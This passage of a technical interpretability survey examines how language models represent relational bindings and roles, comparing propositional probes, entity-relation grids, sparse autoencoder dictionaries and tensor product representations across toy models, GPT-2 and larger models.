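*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* repeated this test with the grid of entities and relations, using the same model and 400 texts from the same template. The researchers trained a projection to predict an entity's number from the activation at the gender word. For "female" in the example, the right output is 2, because the CEO is the second person in the text. The table gives the accuracy of all three methods. The researchers estimated the first two rows from the bar charts in the 2024 paper.

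| Method | Text fits the stereotype | Text contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similarity in the binding subspace | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Grid of entities and relations | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The grid readout had an advantage because it was trained on texts labelled with the correct entity. Those texts used different words from the test texts but seem to have followed the same template. Feng and colleagues estimated their subspace from sentences about where people live, then applied it to gender without further training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the grid is the better monitor for unfamiliar texts.

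If the right entity can be read 94% of the time from texts that contradict the stereotype, most of the bindings were intact, which affects the claim about bias in binding. Some of the similarity measure's errors may then come from the stereotype influencing an imperfect measure, rather than from a mistake in the model's binding.

### What the statements leave out

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes a philosophical case for decoding propositions, calls the method suggestive but "highly regimented and far from open-ended". The probes are limited to words on fixed lists. The 2024 paper introduces them with the example "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", but Alice, Bob and Laos aren't on the lists. Adding a word requires a new vector, and adding a relation requires a kind of attribute that no other relation uses.

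The grid eases the second restriction. Its relation number distinguishes the city where Brad was born from the one where he lives. The grid also works with three people, whereas the similarity measure became too noisy with more than two and didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The indices remained readable in texts that describe one entity, move on to others and then return to the first. For real documents, the cell-based paper averaged the activations across the tokens of each multi-token attribute, so the readout isn't limited to single-token words. However, it worked well only on documents that resembled the training set.

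However, the grid's output is harder to read, because someone still has to look up which entity and relation a pair such as [2,2] stands for. A readout that covered the grid's range and also produced plain statements, as propositional probes do, would need to add names to those numbers.

Some facts involve more than two items. One text that Feng and Steinhardt used in 2023 describes a Carol from Italy who likes arts and a Carol from Japan who likes hunting. Splitting this into pairs gives four facts: a Carol comes from Italy, a Carol comes from Japan, a Carol likes arts, and a Carol likes hunting. These pairs do not show which hobby belongs to the Carol from Italy.

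Changes over time are also a problem. If Carol moves from Italy to Japan halfway through a story, the method would probably list both countries, because it has no way to remove the first. A better readout might not fix this, since the model may have no up-to-date record to read. Tang and colleagues' probes found no full record of the boxes at the end of the prompt in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work, along with the binding of roles to fillers.

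The formula can't distinguish the roles of two people in a relation. In "protect Carol from Samuel", both people come from the list of names, so there is no attribute to assign and the method returns nothing. Adding a Protect relation wouldn't be enough, because the similarity measure is symmetric, so d(Carol, Samuel) always equals d(Samuel, Carol). It could show that the two names belong together, but not which of them is the threat.

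The decoded statements also don't record attitudes. "Carol lives in Italy", "Carol wants to live in Italy" and "Samuel claims that Carol lives in Italy" could all produce LivesIn(Carol, Italy), because the method discards everything except the name and the country. The entry would also be the same whether the model treats the statement as true, merely repeats it from the prompt, or treats it as a goal. The grid's relation number could help capture Carol's attitudes, since loving a city and living in it are separate relations there, but it doesn't indicate whether the model treats the statement as true or as a goal.

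## What sparse autoencoders recover when the binding code is known

Feng and colleagues could build probes for bindings because they already had a good idea of how the model represents them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from activations alone, without that prior knowledge. One way to check whether those features include bindings is to train an SAE on a model whose binding code is already known, then compare the SAE's features with that code. So far, researchers have mostly done this with very small models, because those are the ones they can fully reverse-engineer.

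### Too many features, or none

Wattenberg and Viégas predicted that SAEs could get bindings wrong by returning several features for one concept or by missing relational information altogether. The survey calls this missed information "dark matter."

The first prediction follows from a short calculation. Suppose an activation has the form z = x + Ay, where x and y are each the sum of a few vectors from the same collection v₁, …, v_m, and A is a random matrix. Multiplying by A turns each vᵢ into a new vector Avᵢ, which is nearly at right angles to all the original ones. So z is the sum of a few vectors out of 2m, and a good dictionary method should return all of them:

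v₁, …, v_m, Av₁, …, Av_m

The vectors vᵢ and Avᵢ represent the same concept in two places, so they are echo features. An ordered list of three items would produce 3m features, and a tree could produce more.

These duplicates might help an analyst read roles. If x holds the protected party and y holds the threat, then v_Alice represents Alice as the protected party and Av_Alice represents Alice as the threat. But an analyst who inspects example texts will see both features active when a text mentions Alice, and may well label both "Alice". Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many features onto their duplicates. That transformation would be A, and finding it would show which features represent the same concept in different roles.

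Dark matter could arise if models multiply vectors instead of adding them. The simplest scheme is r = xyᵀ, a table of every number in x times every number in y, which a real model would have to compress to fit into an activation. Each pair of concepts gets its own direction, so m concepts give m² possible features. In the survey's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get a feature while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. Binding IDs are another possible source of dark matter, because a tag refers to nothing outside the text it belongs to.

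Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural and call for, among other things, experiments on toy models that learn to compose concepts by themselves.

### A transformer that looks up facts by address

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports such an experiment. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a blog post about a fellowship project, almost certainly describes the same work in detail. Neither mentions the other, but the model, circuit and main figures match. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, who also worked on the study of SAE dictionary sizes discussed earlier, mentored the project.

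The model has two layers with two attention heads each, and no feed-forward networks. It was trained on 16 million examples. Each example lists five to eight facts, and each fact consists of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, like "Alice lives-in Paris,". The question gives the relation before the entity ("lives-in Alice ?"), and the model has to answer "Paris". This reversed order prevents the model from succeeding by continuing a phrase it has already seen. The trained model answered every test question correctly.

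It does this in two stages:

1. In the first layer, one head brings the first entity and the relation to the comma at the end of each fact. Together they form an address. The other head brings the second entity, which is the answer, to the same comma.
2. At the question mark, the address head collects the entity and relation from the question. In the second layer, both heads compare them with the address at every comma and read the answer from the comma that matches.

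Linear probes support this division of roles between the two heads. Probes on the address head's output decoded the entity, the relation and their combination with 100% accuracy, but the answer with 0%. Probes on the other head's output decoded the answer with 100% accuracy. The correct comma had the highest match score in every test prompt.

To see how the model builds an address, the researchers averaged the address head's output for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs. They compared each average with a simple sum:

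address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u_entity + v_relation

Here μ is a vector shared by all addresses, and u and v are vectors specific to the entity and the relation. The sum accounted for 99.8% of the variation between pairs. So the model did not memorise a separate vector for each pair, though with only 1,000 pairs it could have.

Adding the two vectors preserves the pairing here because each comma holds only one fact. Summing two facts into one vector would lose their pairings, as in the four-number example at the start.

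The researchers then tested whether the model uses the address by copying the one needed to answer the question onto the comma of a wrong fact. The model no longer clearly favoured either answer, as expected when two commas match. When they also corrupted the address at the comma of the correct fact, the model switched to the wrong answer. The average gap between the two answers' scores went from 24.46 in favour of the correct answer to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one.

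### What the dictionary contained

Probes can read this binding code, and the model demonstrably uses it. The researchers trained one SAE on the output of the address head, which contains only the address, and another on the residual stream at the comma after the first layer, which contains both the address and the answer. Each SAE had 1,024 features, with an average of eight active per activation. Both reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, explaining about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively.

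They scored the features with a measure called best-F1. For the class "Alice", say, precision is the share of a feature's active cases that involve Alice, and recall is the share of Alice's cases on which the feature is active. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Investigating Relational Composition* takes the highest F1 that any single feature achieves for each class and averages these over classes, so a perfect score is 1. At the address head, the score was 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. In the residual stream, it was 0.958 for the answer but only 0.195 for the full address. A linear probe on the same residual-stream activations identified the full address every time.

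*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* concludes in its abstract that SAEs do not recover the joint address as clean individual features. This is true, but the best-F1 score of 0.195 is much weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Best-F1 measures how well a single feature detects each address, and a dictionary could represent the address perfectly with one feature for the entity and another for the relation. If we assume 100 entities and 10 relations, all equally common, which fits the 1,000 pairs and 100 possible answers in the write-up, a perfect "Alice" feature is active for Alice in all ten relations. As a detector of "Alice lives in", it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18.

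| Dictionary | Entity | Relation | Full address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, one feature per entity and one per relation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Ideal, one feature per full address | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Measured at the address head | 0.585 | 0.778 | |
| Measured in the residual stream | | | 0.195 |

The measured score for the full address is slightly higher than that of an ideal dictionary with separate entities and relations, so the score alone does not show whether the SAE worked.

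The size of the dictionary matters less, though it does put whole-address features at a disadvantage. In the residual stream, one feature for each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 answers would take 1,100 entries, and there were only 1,024. But even with 100 entries used for the answers, an SAE could still cover more than 900 addresses, so the shortage can't explain a score near 0.2. A more relevant factor is that training gave the SAE no reason to prefer whole addresses. Leask and colleagues' blue-square example depended on a penalty for each active feature, which favors one compound feature over two simple ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* investigates whether this penalty can lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the features underlying them. Here the SAE could use eight active features and had only three things to represent, so it gained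 nothing by combining them.

The scores for entities and relations are the better evidence against the SAE. An ideal dictionary of separate parts would score 1.00 on both, but the SAE scored 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations at the address head, where nothing else interfered. The write-up also describes the address features in the residual stream as much less compact than those at the head. So the SAE didn't find whole addresses or cleanly recover their parts.

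How bad this is depends on how the features are imperfect, which best-F1 doesn't measure. If the SAE split Alice's cases evenly between two features that were active for nobody else, each would score 0.67. With three such features, each would score 0.5. In either case, a reader who knew about the split could still identify Alice every time. A score of 0.585 might also come from a feature that is active for Alice and several unrelated people, which would be much less useful.

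In *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, the model kept its full accuracy when it used the SAE's reconstructed activations. The SAE computes these from the feature values alone, so those values must still contain the address in some form. If a linear probe W reads the address from the reconstructed activation W_dec f(x) + b_dec, then the combined matrix W·W_dec reads it directly from f(x). But the dictionary lacks a small set of entries that a person could label and read. *Investigating Relational Composition* makes a similarly modest claim, calling the finding "not a full dark-matter result" but a small example of the concern.

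A different SAE might also have done better. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts and may miss concepts arranged in other ways, and this project used only one design. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes poor SAE results to the encoder, which computes the active features with one fixed calculation. Older sparse-coding methods instead search for the best few dictionary entries separately for each activation. If the encoder were the problem here, the same dictionary would give cleaner features under such a search, which would be quite easy to check.

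### Order stored as an amount

In the address model, each entity and relation at least has its own direction. *Order by Scale* describes an attention-only transformer that stores the order of two items in how much of each it mixes into one vector. The later study of SAEs on this transformer describes the transformer's task as copying an ordered pair of tokens.

An attention head can easily produce such a mixture. It applies the same value matrix at every position, so a single head can't send the first token to one slot and the second to another, as Ax + By does. It can, however, give them different weights. Let Alice be (1,0) and Bob be (0,1), and suppose the head gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever name comes first and 0.3 to the other:

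- Alice, Bob: 0.7 × (1,0) + 0.3 × (0,1) = (0.7, 0.3)
- Bob, Alice: 0.7 × (0,1) + 0.3 × (1,0) = (0.3, 0.7)

A dictionary with one feature for Alice and one for Bob has both active in both cases, so a list of active features doesn't show the order. There are no echo features to show it either, because Alice has the same direction in both places. The order can still be recovered from the features' values, since Alice's value minus Bob's is 0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. An SAE could learn an on/off feature for "Alice before Bob" with an encoder row of (1,−1), but every other pair of names would need its own feature.

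*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this toy model and found features whose values correspond to different orders. In one SAE, one feature's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98% of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Multiplying the value of the one strongly correlated feature made the model swap its two output tokens in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active.

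So the SAE recovered some information about order, and the model uses it. But multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, so the two percentages imply that the feature was active in only about 64% of cases. In the other 36%, an analyst would have to find the order somewhere else.

These results matter for any method that counts only which features are active, including the signatures that Bolik and colleagues compared. The F1 score also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that was weakly active for everyone and strongly active for Alice would score badly even though its value distinguishes her. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) point out this limitation in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. The values are easy to keep, but a reader also has to know what they mean. A value of 0.7 for "Alice" might mean that she came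 first, that she is the protected party, or that the text is mostly about her.

### Names and roles in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues got more encouraging results from GPT-2 Small, a real language model, though a small and old one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that it produces this answer using some attention heads that detect the repeated name, others that suppress attention to it, and a third group that copies the remaining name to the output.

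This task is closer to "protect Alice from Bob" than most binding experiments are, because both roles draw on the same list of names. Mary is the recipient in one sentence and the giver in another, so a feature for "Mary as the recipient" is a role-filler feature. The parallel is inexact because the giver is always the repeated name. The circuit works by detecting repetition, so it may not represent giving itself.

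Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary using the correct answers. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where she is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. They computed similar vectors for each repeated name and for the order of the two names. Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average approximated its activations in the circuit well.

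A richer dictionary, with a separate vector for each name in each position, reproduced the simple sum of a name vector and a position vector. So name and position combine additively in GPT-2, much as entity and relation do in the toy model's addresses. A dictionary that described each sentence by its first, second and third names did poorly, which suggests that the circuit distinguishes names by their role in the task more than by their order.

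The main test of the SAEs was whether they allow precise edits. To change the recipient from John to Mary, the experimenters removed one SAE feature from an activation and added another. They checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with an activation from a real sentence about Mary. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this measurement, a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 features, could pass the test by replacing the whole activation.

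Two newer SAE designs, gated and TopK, did about as well as the reference dictionary. They did best when the experimenters picked the features that brought the activation closest to the target, and somewhat less well when the experimenters picked features by their apparent meaning. The original SAE design did much worse.

But the SAEs that did well were trained only on sentences from this task. SAEs of the original design trained on general web text were worse at editing than their counterparts trained on the task. In a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data also fell short, because changing up to eight of their features did not have the full effect of the reference vectors. The dictionaries people use to monitor large models are also trained on general text, so these weaker results are probably the better guide to them.

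Even the task-trained SAEs mostly missed the giver role in one part of the circuit. At the last word of the sentence, one attention head forms a query that contains both names, and removing either one changes the model's output by a similar amount. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on this query with sixteen combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty. With the best settings, 85% of the names as recipients had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 10% of the names as givers.

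The vectors for recipients are slightly longer than those for givers, and the experimenters suspected that this was why the SAEs often missed the givers. As they shrank the recipient part of the activations, the SAEs found steadily more givers. A simple simulation with random vectors of matching lengths showed a similar effect. This error is worrying for anyone reading roles from a list of features, because the list would usually name the recipient and leave out the giver, with no sign that a name was missing.

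The SAEs also split simple distinctions. Which name comes first is binary, but they typically used ten or more features for it. Each feature was active for a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. Features from different training runs and datasets were more alike than chance, so the splitting wasn't merely overfitting. In a toy model, an SAE with many such fragments can achieve a lower training loss than one with the two ideal features, however much data it is trained on. SAEs may also have split the entities in the address model, whose scores are compatible with this.

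### Word positions as separate examples

The bindings discussed so far are each contained in a single activation. SAEs face a further problem when the model instead marks "Alice" and "Paris" with matching tags at different positions. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to how SAEs are trained.

An SAE's training loss is a sum over word positions, with a separate error and penalty for each. Minimising a sum of this kind is equivalent to assuming that the features at different positions are statistically independent:

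P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Here z_t is the list of feature values at position t, R is the penalty, and λ is its strength. Shuffling the individual activations across all the training texts would not change the total loss. So nothing in the training rewards an SAE for using a common feature to mark that "Alice" and "Paris" belong together.

Real activations are far from independent across positions. Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 positions could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. (Some of this is expected, because 500 vectors span many directions.) They also found that activations become more complex as a text goes on, while a standard SAE assumes that about the same number of features is enough at every position. If an activation contains more features than the SAE allows for, two nearly identical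 activations can get different lists of features.

The independence assumption limits what training encourages an SAE to learn, not what the SAE can represent. Feng and colleagues suspect that a name and its attribute have the same tag in the middle layers of Tulu-2-13b. If so, the tag is a direction that recurs in many activations, and an SAE could learn it like any other direction, without using the fact that it appears on both a name and its attribute.

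Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier positions and a part that is new. Unlike existing SAEs, it correctly parsed garden-path sentences, which at first lead readers to attach a word to the wrong phrase. Parsing these sentences is at least related to binding, since it concerns which words go together.

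### Dictionaries for large models

A short search found no published test of whether a large model's dictionary recovers known bindings. The closest work is an appendix to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of features active on an unusually large share of words. Some of these features in the middle layers stay active over whole stretches of text, and the researchers suspect that they bind each stretch to what it is about.

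They asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe one such feature from five examples. When all five came from the same text, the description was fairly specific (references to violence, death or other negative events). When they came from different texts, it was more general, something like "a specific named concept within a broader category", such as a particular martial art, plant or medical condition. One would expect this of a reusable tag, because its meaning would depend on the text. Steering with the feature also seemed to make the model bring up the relevant concepts, which the researchers count as evidence for the binding explanation.

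This interpretation remains tentative. The researchers note that descriptions of any feature may become more specific when all the examples come from one text, and they couldn't rule out that the feature represents something abstract that people can't interpret. The experiment also doesn't involve two entities that could be confused. A feature that links a paragraph to its topic might not help determine whether Alice or Bob lives in Paris.

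Existing theory is enough for a proper test. Feng and Steinhardt showed how to measure the vector that turns the first tag into the second, and that adding it reverses a model's answers. Someone could run an SAE on the activation at "France" before and after adding this vector to see which features change. They could then make the same change using only those features and check whether the answers still reverse. If the same few features changed for every country, food and colour, the dictionary would contain the tags. If different features changed for each word, the dictionary would have few or no features for the tags.

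## Who did what to whom inside one sentence vector

If a model packed a whole instruction, including its roles, into one vector, it would not need matching tags at separate words. In a model that reads left to right, the natural place for this vector is the full stop, the first position with access to every word of the sentence. An SAE applied there could list all the roles at once.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether such sentence vectors encode the roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences with the same or reversed roles and found only weak traces of the roles in the vectors of four models. Zhang and McCoy read the subject and object of a sentence from a single vector almost perfectly. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies tested the vectors.

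### What makes two sentences alike

In "The lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent, who acts, and the author is the patient, who is acted on. Denning and colleagues wrote 94 sentences like this one and compared each with four variants:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

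The important comparison is between the two variants that keep the original nouns and verb. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in the passive voice, while "The author saved the lawyer" stays active but swaps who saved whom.

The researchers ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all trained only to predict words. They used the activation at the full stop as the sentence vector. For BERT, which reads in both directions, they used the activation at an extra token at the start of the text. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate this measure, so they first rescaled each coordinate by its usual average and spread.

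In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was (z between 6.86 and 8.34, far beyond chance). It was also closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer" was, though that sentence is active too and means nearly the same as the original. Sharing the exact words and syntax therefore affected similarity more than sharing the roles did. These figures come from each model's last layer, but the main result held across layers.

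By contrast, 117 people who rated sentence pairs for similarity from 1 to 100 scored the passive version well above the reversed one (z = 9.27). They scored the reversed version no higher than the variant that changed the roles, the voice and the words.

The participants and the models produced sharply different results, but they also had different tasks. People asked to judge how similar two sentences are will probably think about what the sentences mean. A model's vector at a full stop helps it predict the next word, and training on that task doesn't directly reward placing sentences with the same meaning close together.

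### Looking for roles in part of the vector

Roles might occupy only a small part of the vector and so have little effect on overall similarity. To look for them, Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about giving. Each set used twelve constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and each construction appeared twice, once with the man as the giver and once with the woman.

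They subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and trained a linear classifier on the difference to predict whether the two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, so a pattern specific to one construction wouldn't help.

Its accuracy was mostly below 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The best result came from GPT-2's fifth layer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667, but accuracy at that layer ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions the researchers held out. In the nearest human equivalent, 70.3% of participants gave higher similarity ratings to pairs with the same roles.

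A classifier could fail this test even if the vector clearly encoded the giver. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. A probe for the giver needs only that coordinate. But subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 if the roles match and +2 or −2 if they are reversed. A linear classifier has a single cutoff, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. At best it gets three of the four combinations right. If +2 and −2 are equally common, training doesn't favour either, and the classifier may end up at chance.

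Denning and colleagues also tried concatenating the two vectors, which raises the same difficulty, and got similar or weaker results. The low scores show that no simple signal for "same roles" stands out across constructions, but they are much weaker evidence that a probe couldn't identify the giver from one vector.

Attention heads gave better results. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the researchers trained a classifier on the attention weights between the main words of the two sentences. The best head reached 0.79 and did about equally well however much the constructions differed. This classifier was also linear, so a linear classifier can succeed at the task, though it needs more than a single coordinate of the kind just described. In the best head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, wherever the two appeared.

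The researchers tested heads only in BERT, because in the other three models a word can't attend to later words. They also didn't test whether this head affects BERT's predictions. Analysts normally train SAEs on activations, not on attention weights, so a head could track the agent perfectly while the feature dictionary had no entry for it.

Some single neurons also seem to track roles. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that respond selectively to agents, locations or times. Disabling them showed that the agent neurons mattered in small models but interfered in large ones, while the time neurons mattered at every size. But a neuron active for any agent identifies only the role. To learn who the agent is, a reader has to combine the role with a name at the same word position, as in a per-token list.

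### Names in rows, roles in columns

Zhang and McCoy start from a formula for storing names and roles together, the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table of every number in f times every number in r. A sentence is the sum of the tables for its filler-role pairs:

E = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

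Let Alice be (1,0) and Bob (0,1), and let the protected party be (1,0) and the threat (0,1). The rows of each table then stand for Alice and Bob, and the columns for protected party and threat:

- Protect Alice from Bob: Alice ⊗ protected + Bob ⊗ threat = [[1,0],[0,0]] + [[0,0],[0,1]] = [[1,0],[0,1]]
- Protect Bob from Alice: Bob ⊗ protected + Alice ⊗ threat = [[0,0],[1,0]] + [[0,1],[0,0]] = [[0,1],[1,0]]

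Simply adding the names and roles gave the same sum for both instructions. Multiplying each name by its role before adding keeps them apart.

Multiplying the table by an unbinding vector, u, gives the entity that fills a role. The dot product of u must be 1 with the chosen role and 0 with every other role. For the threat, u is (0,1), which picks out the second column. The first instruction gives (0,1), which is Bob, and the second gives (1,0), which is Alice.

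This works even if the role vectors point in similar directions, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the role vector for the threat is (0.8,0.6) instead. The two instructions become [[1,0],[0.8,0.6]] and [[0.8,0.6],[1,0]]. The unbinding vector for the threat is now (0,5/3), and it returns exactly Bob for the first and Alice for the second. But the cosine similarity between the two tables rises from 0 to 0.8. If the role vectors were even closer, the tables for opposite instructions would be almost identical. They would still be readable in principle, but the unbinding vector would have to be longer, which would magnify any noise.

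### How well the formula fits

An activation is a single column of numbers, so Zhang and McCoy flatten the table into a column, vec(E), and multiply it by a learned matrix:

h = W vec(E) + b

Here b stands for whatever all the sentences have in common. They fitted the formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", which combine 77 occupations, each as subject or object, with five verbs. On held-out sentences, the formula accounted for 90% to 94% of the variation (R²) in the vectors from three embedding models, which are trained to sum up a text in one vector. For three language models, they used the last layer's activation at the full stop, and the formula accounted for 64% to 74%. They suggest that the fit is looser because language models aren't trained to make that activation a summary of the sentence.

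The part of the sentence vector that the formula fits seems to be the part that identifies the nouns. In Qwen3-8B, where R² was 0.71, ordinary linear probes were right 99.9% of the time for both subjects and objects in the test sentences. Guessing among 77 occupations would be right about 1.3% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also calculated probes from the fitted formula by inverting W and applying the unbinding vectors. These were right 99.7% of the time for subjects and 98.3% for objects.

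The formula also works for pairings that were absent from the fitting data. In another test, seven occupations never appeared as subjects in that data and seven others never appeared as objects. For the embedding models, average R² was 0.95 on sentences with these new pairings and 0.97 on the rest. A scheme with an unrelated vector for every pairing would have no fitted vector for "professor as subject" if professors had appeared only as objects. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that their own fits generalise in the same way, which they take as evidence that language models build role-filler pairs from reusable parts.

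Evidence that models use this structure is more mixed. Zhang and McCoy used the formula to predict the effects of activation patching, and its predictions were almost perfect. But the patches replaced one subject with another, a linguist with an actor, and didn't swap roles. They had an effect at the subject's word in early layers and at the last word of the prompt in late layers, so they don't show that the model relies on the full stop.

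McCoy and colleagues tested binding more directly by editing a network's representation of a text in which the clever doctor helped the lawyer. When they changed the representation so that "clever" belonged to the object, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

### Low similarity, accurate probes

Cosine similarity counts agreement on every coordinate, while a probe can ignore all but the few it needs. Consider a vector with five numbers. The first four stand for lawyer-as-agent, lawyer-as-patient, author-as-agent and author-as-patient, and the fifth is +3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one:

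| Sentence | Vector | Similarity to the first | First number minus third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (1,0,0,1,3) | 1.00 | +1 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (0,1,1,0,3) | 0.82 | −1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (1,0,0,1,−3) | −0.64 | +1 |

The reversed sentence has a high similarity to the original and the passive one has a low similarity, the same order Denning and colleagues found. Subtracting the third number from the first still identifies the agent every time. Their rescaling wouldn't necessarily prevent this order in a real model, because information about syntax can be spread over many coordinates, each of which affects the similarity.

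This explains how both results can be true, but it assumes that "lawyer as agent" has the same direction in active and passive sentences. Zhang and McCoy couldn't test that assumption because they fitted only active sentences.

### Role or position

In "the actor will see the chef", the actor is the subject, the agent and the second word. The three always coincide in this template, so a probe that detects only "the second word is *actor*" would score just as well as one that detects the agent.

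McCoy and colleagues note the same overlap in their own simple sentences, and they also tested sentences with more varied syntax. They studied the vectors at full stops in seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, and trained a small transformer to rebuild each sentence from its vector. The small transformer recovered every word of simple subject-verb-object sentences, in every model and at every layer tested. The more varied sentences included passives, subordinate clauses and pairs of clauses joined by a conjunction, and it typically rebuilt more than half of these without a mistake.

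The researchers then fitted tensor products to the vectors with two competing sets of roles. One set described each word by its distance from the beginning and end of the sentence, and the other by its grammatical position, such as subject. The distances fitted much better. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the vector at the full stop mainly captures the order of the words and not the sentence's syntactic structure. (Grammatical positions aren't the same as agent and patient either, since the subject of a passive sentence is the patient.)

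Word order would also account for much of what Denning and colleagues observed. Both key variants swap the nouns in "The lawyer saved the author". The reversed sentence changes nothing else, while the passive also moves the verb and adds "was" and "by". A vector that recorded the position of each word would therefore put the reversed sentence closer to the original than the passive, regardless of how well the model represented the event.

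The difference between role and position matters a great deal for a feature list. A dictionary of position features might return "lawyer, second word" and "author, fifth word". With enough such entries, a reader could reconstruct the sentence, but would then have to parse it to find out who saved whom. The list would distinguish the two instructions about Alice and Bob only in the way their texts already do.

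### Role-filler features in a dictionary

With that caution, Zhang and McCoy's SAE results are the best evidence so far that a feature list can include bindings. They trained top-k SAEs, which learn from the activations alone and keep only the k most active features for each sentence. They also trained supervised SAEs, whose features they assigned in advance to pairings such as "actor as subject", and calculated a third set directly from the tensor formula.

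They scored each feature by the probability that it was more active on a random sentence with its pairing than on one without it. A useless feature would score 50%. The table gives the average score in percent, after fitting the tensor formula.

| Model | R² of the formula | Top-k SAE | Supervised SAE | SAE from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 72.52 | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 92.63 | 97.26 | 99.98 |
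| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 80.84 | 99.40 | 99.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 94.11 | 99.78 | 94.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 93.97 | 99.85 | 99.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 97.94 | 99.45 | 99.92 |

The supervised scores are weak evidence of what an SAE would discover, because the researchers specified which pairings those SAEs should learn. The top-k scores are more relevant but inflated. Zhang and McCoy matched each top-k feature to the pairing that suited it best on the training sentences, then averaged over features. A pairing that no feature represents doesn't lower this average, and several features for one pairing all count towards it.

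A feature can also score high and still raise many false alarms when a pairing is rare. Each noun is the subject of about 1 in 77 sentences, or roughly 39 of the 2,966 in the test set. If a feature for "actor as subject" scores 94%, on average about 175 sentences with a different subject rank above a sentence whose subject is the actor. Someone who labelled the feature by reading its most active sentences might not notice the actor.

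The SAEs that Zhang and McCoy chose for the language models also kept 64 or 128 features active per sentence, although only three words ever change. A sentence has too few pairings for most of those features to each represent a different one.

The training also favoured the SAEs. They were trained for 200 passes over about 24,000 sentences from one template, and for the language models, the researchers chose the SAE versions with the best feature scores on a validation set. A dictionary trained on general text would probably do worse, as it did in Makelov and colleagues' experiments.

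### What the entries cost

Describing this small world takes 159 role-filler features, one for each of the 77 possible subjects, 77 possible objects and five verbs. Using one feature for each whole proposition, such as "actor sees chef", would require 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645. Adding another occupation would require two more role-filler features, compared with 775 more whole-proposition features.

The tensor formula is even more compact, because it needs only 82 filler vectors and three role vectors. An ordinary SAE can't multiply a filler by a role, so it needs a separate entry for each combination, and it may have none for a pairing that was rare or absent in its training data.

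### When two people have the same role

Role-filler features still fail, as described at the start, when a sentence uses the same relation twice. For example, "Alice protects Bob and Carol protects Dan" gives the same four entries as "Alice protects Dan and Carol protects Bob".

A better dictionary with the same kind of entries wouldn't help, because the tensor formula loses the information too. With only these two roles, both sentences become

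(Alice + Carol) ⊗ protector + (Bob + Dan) ⊗ protected

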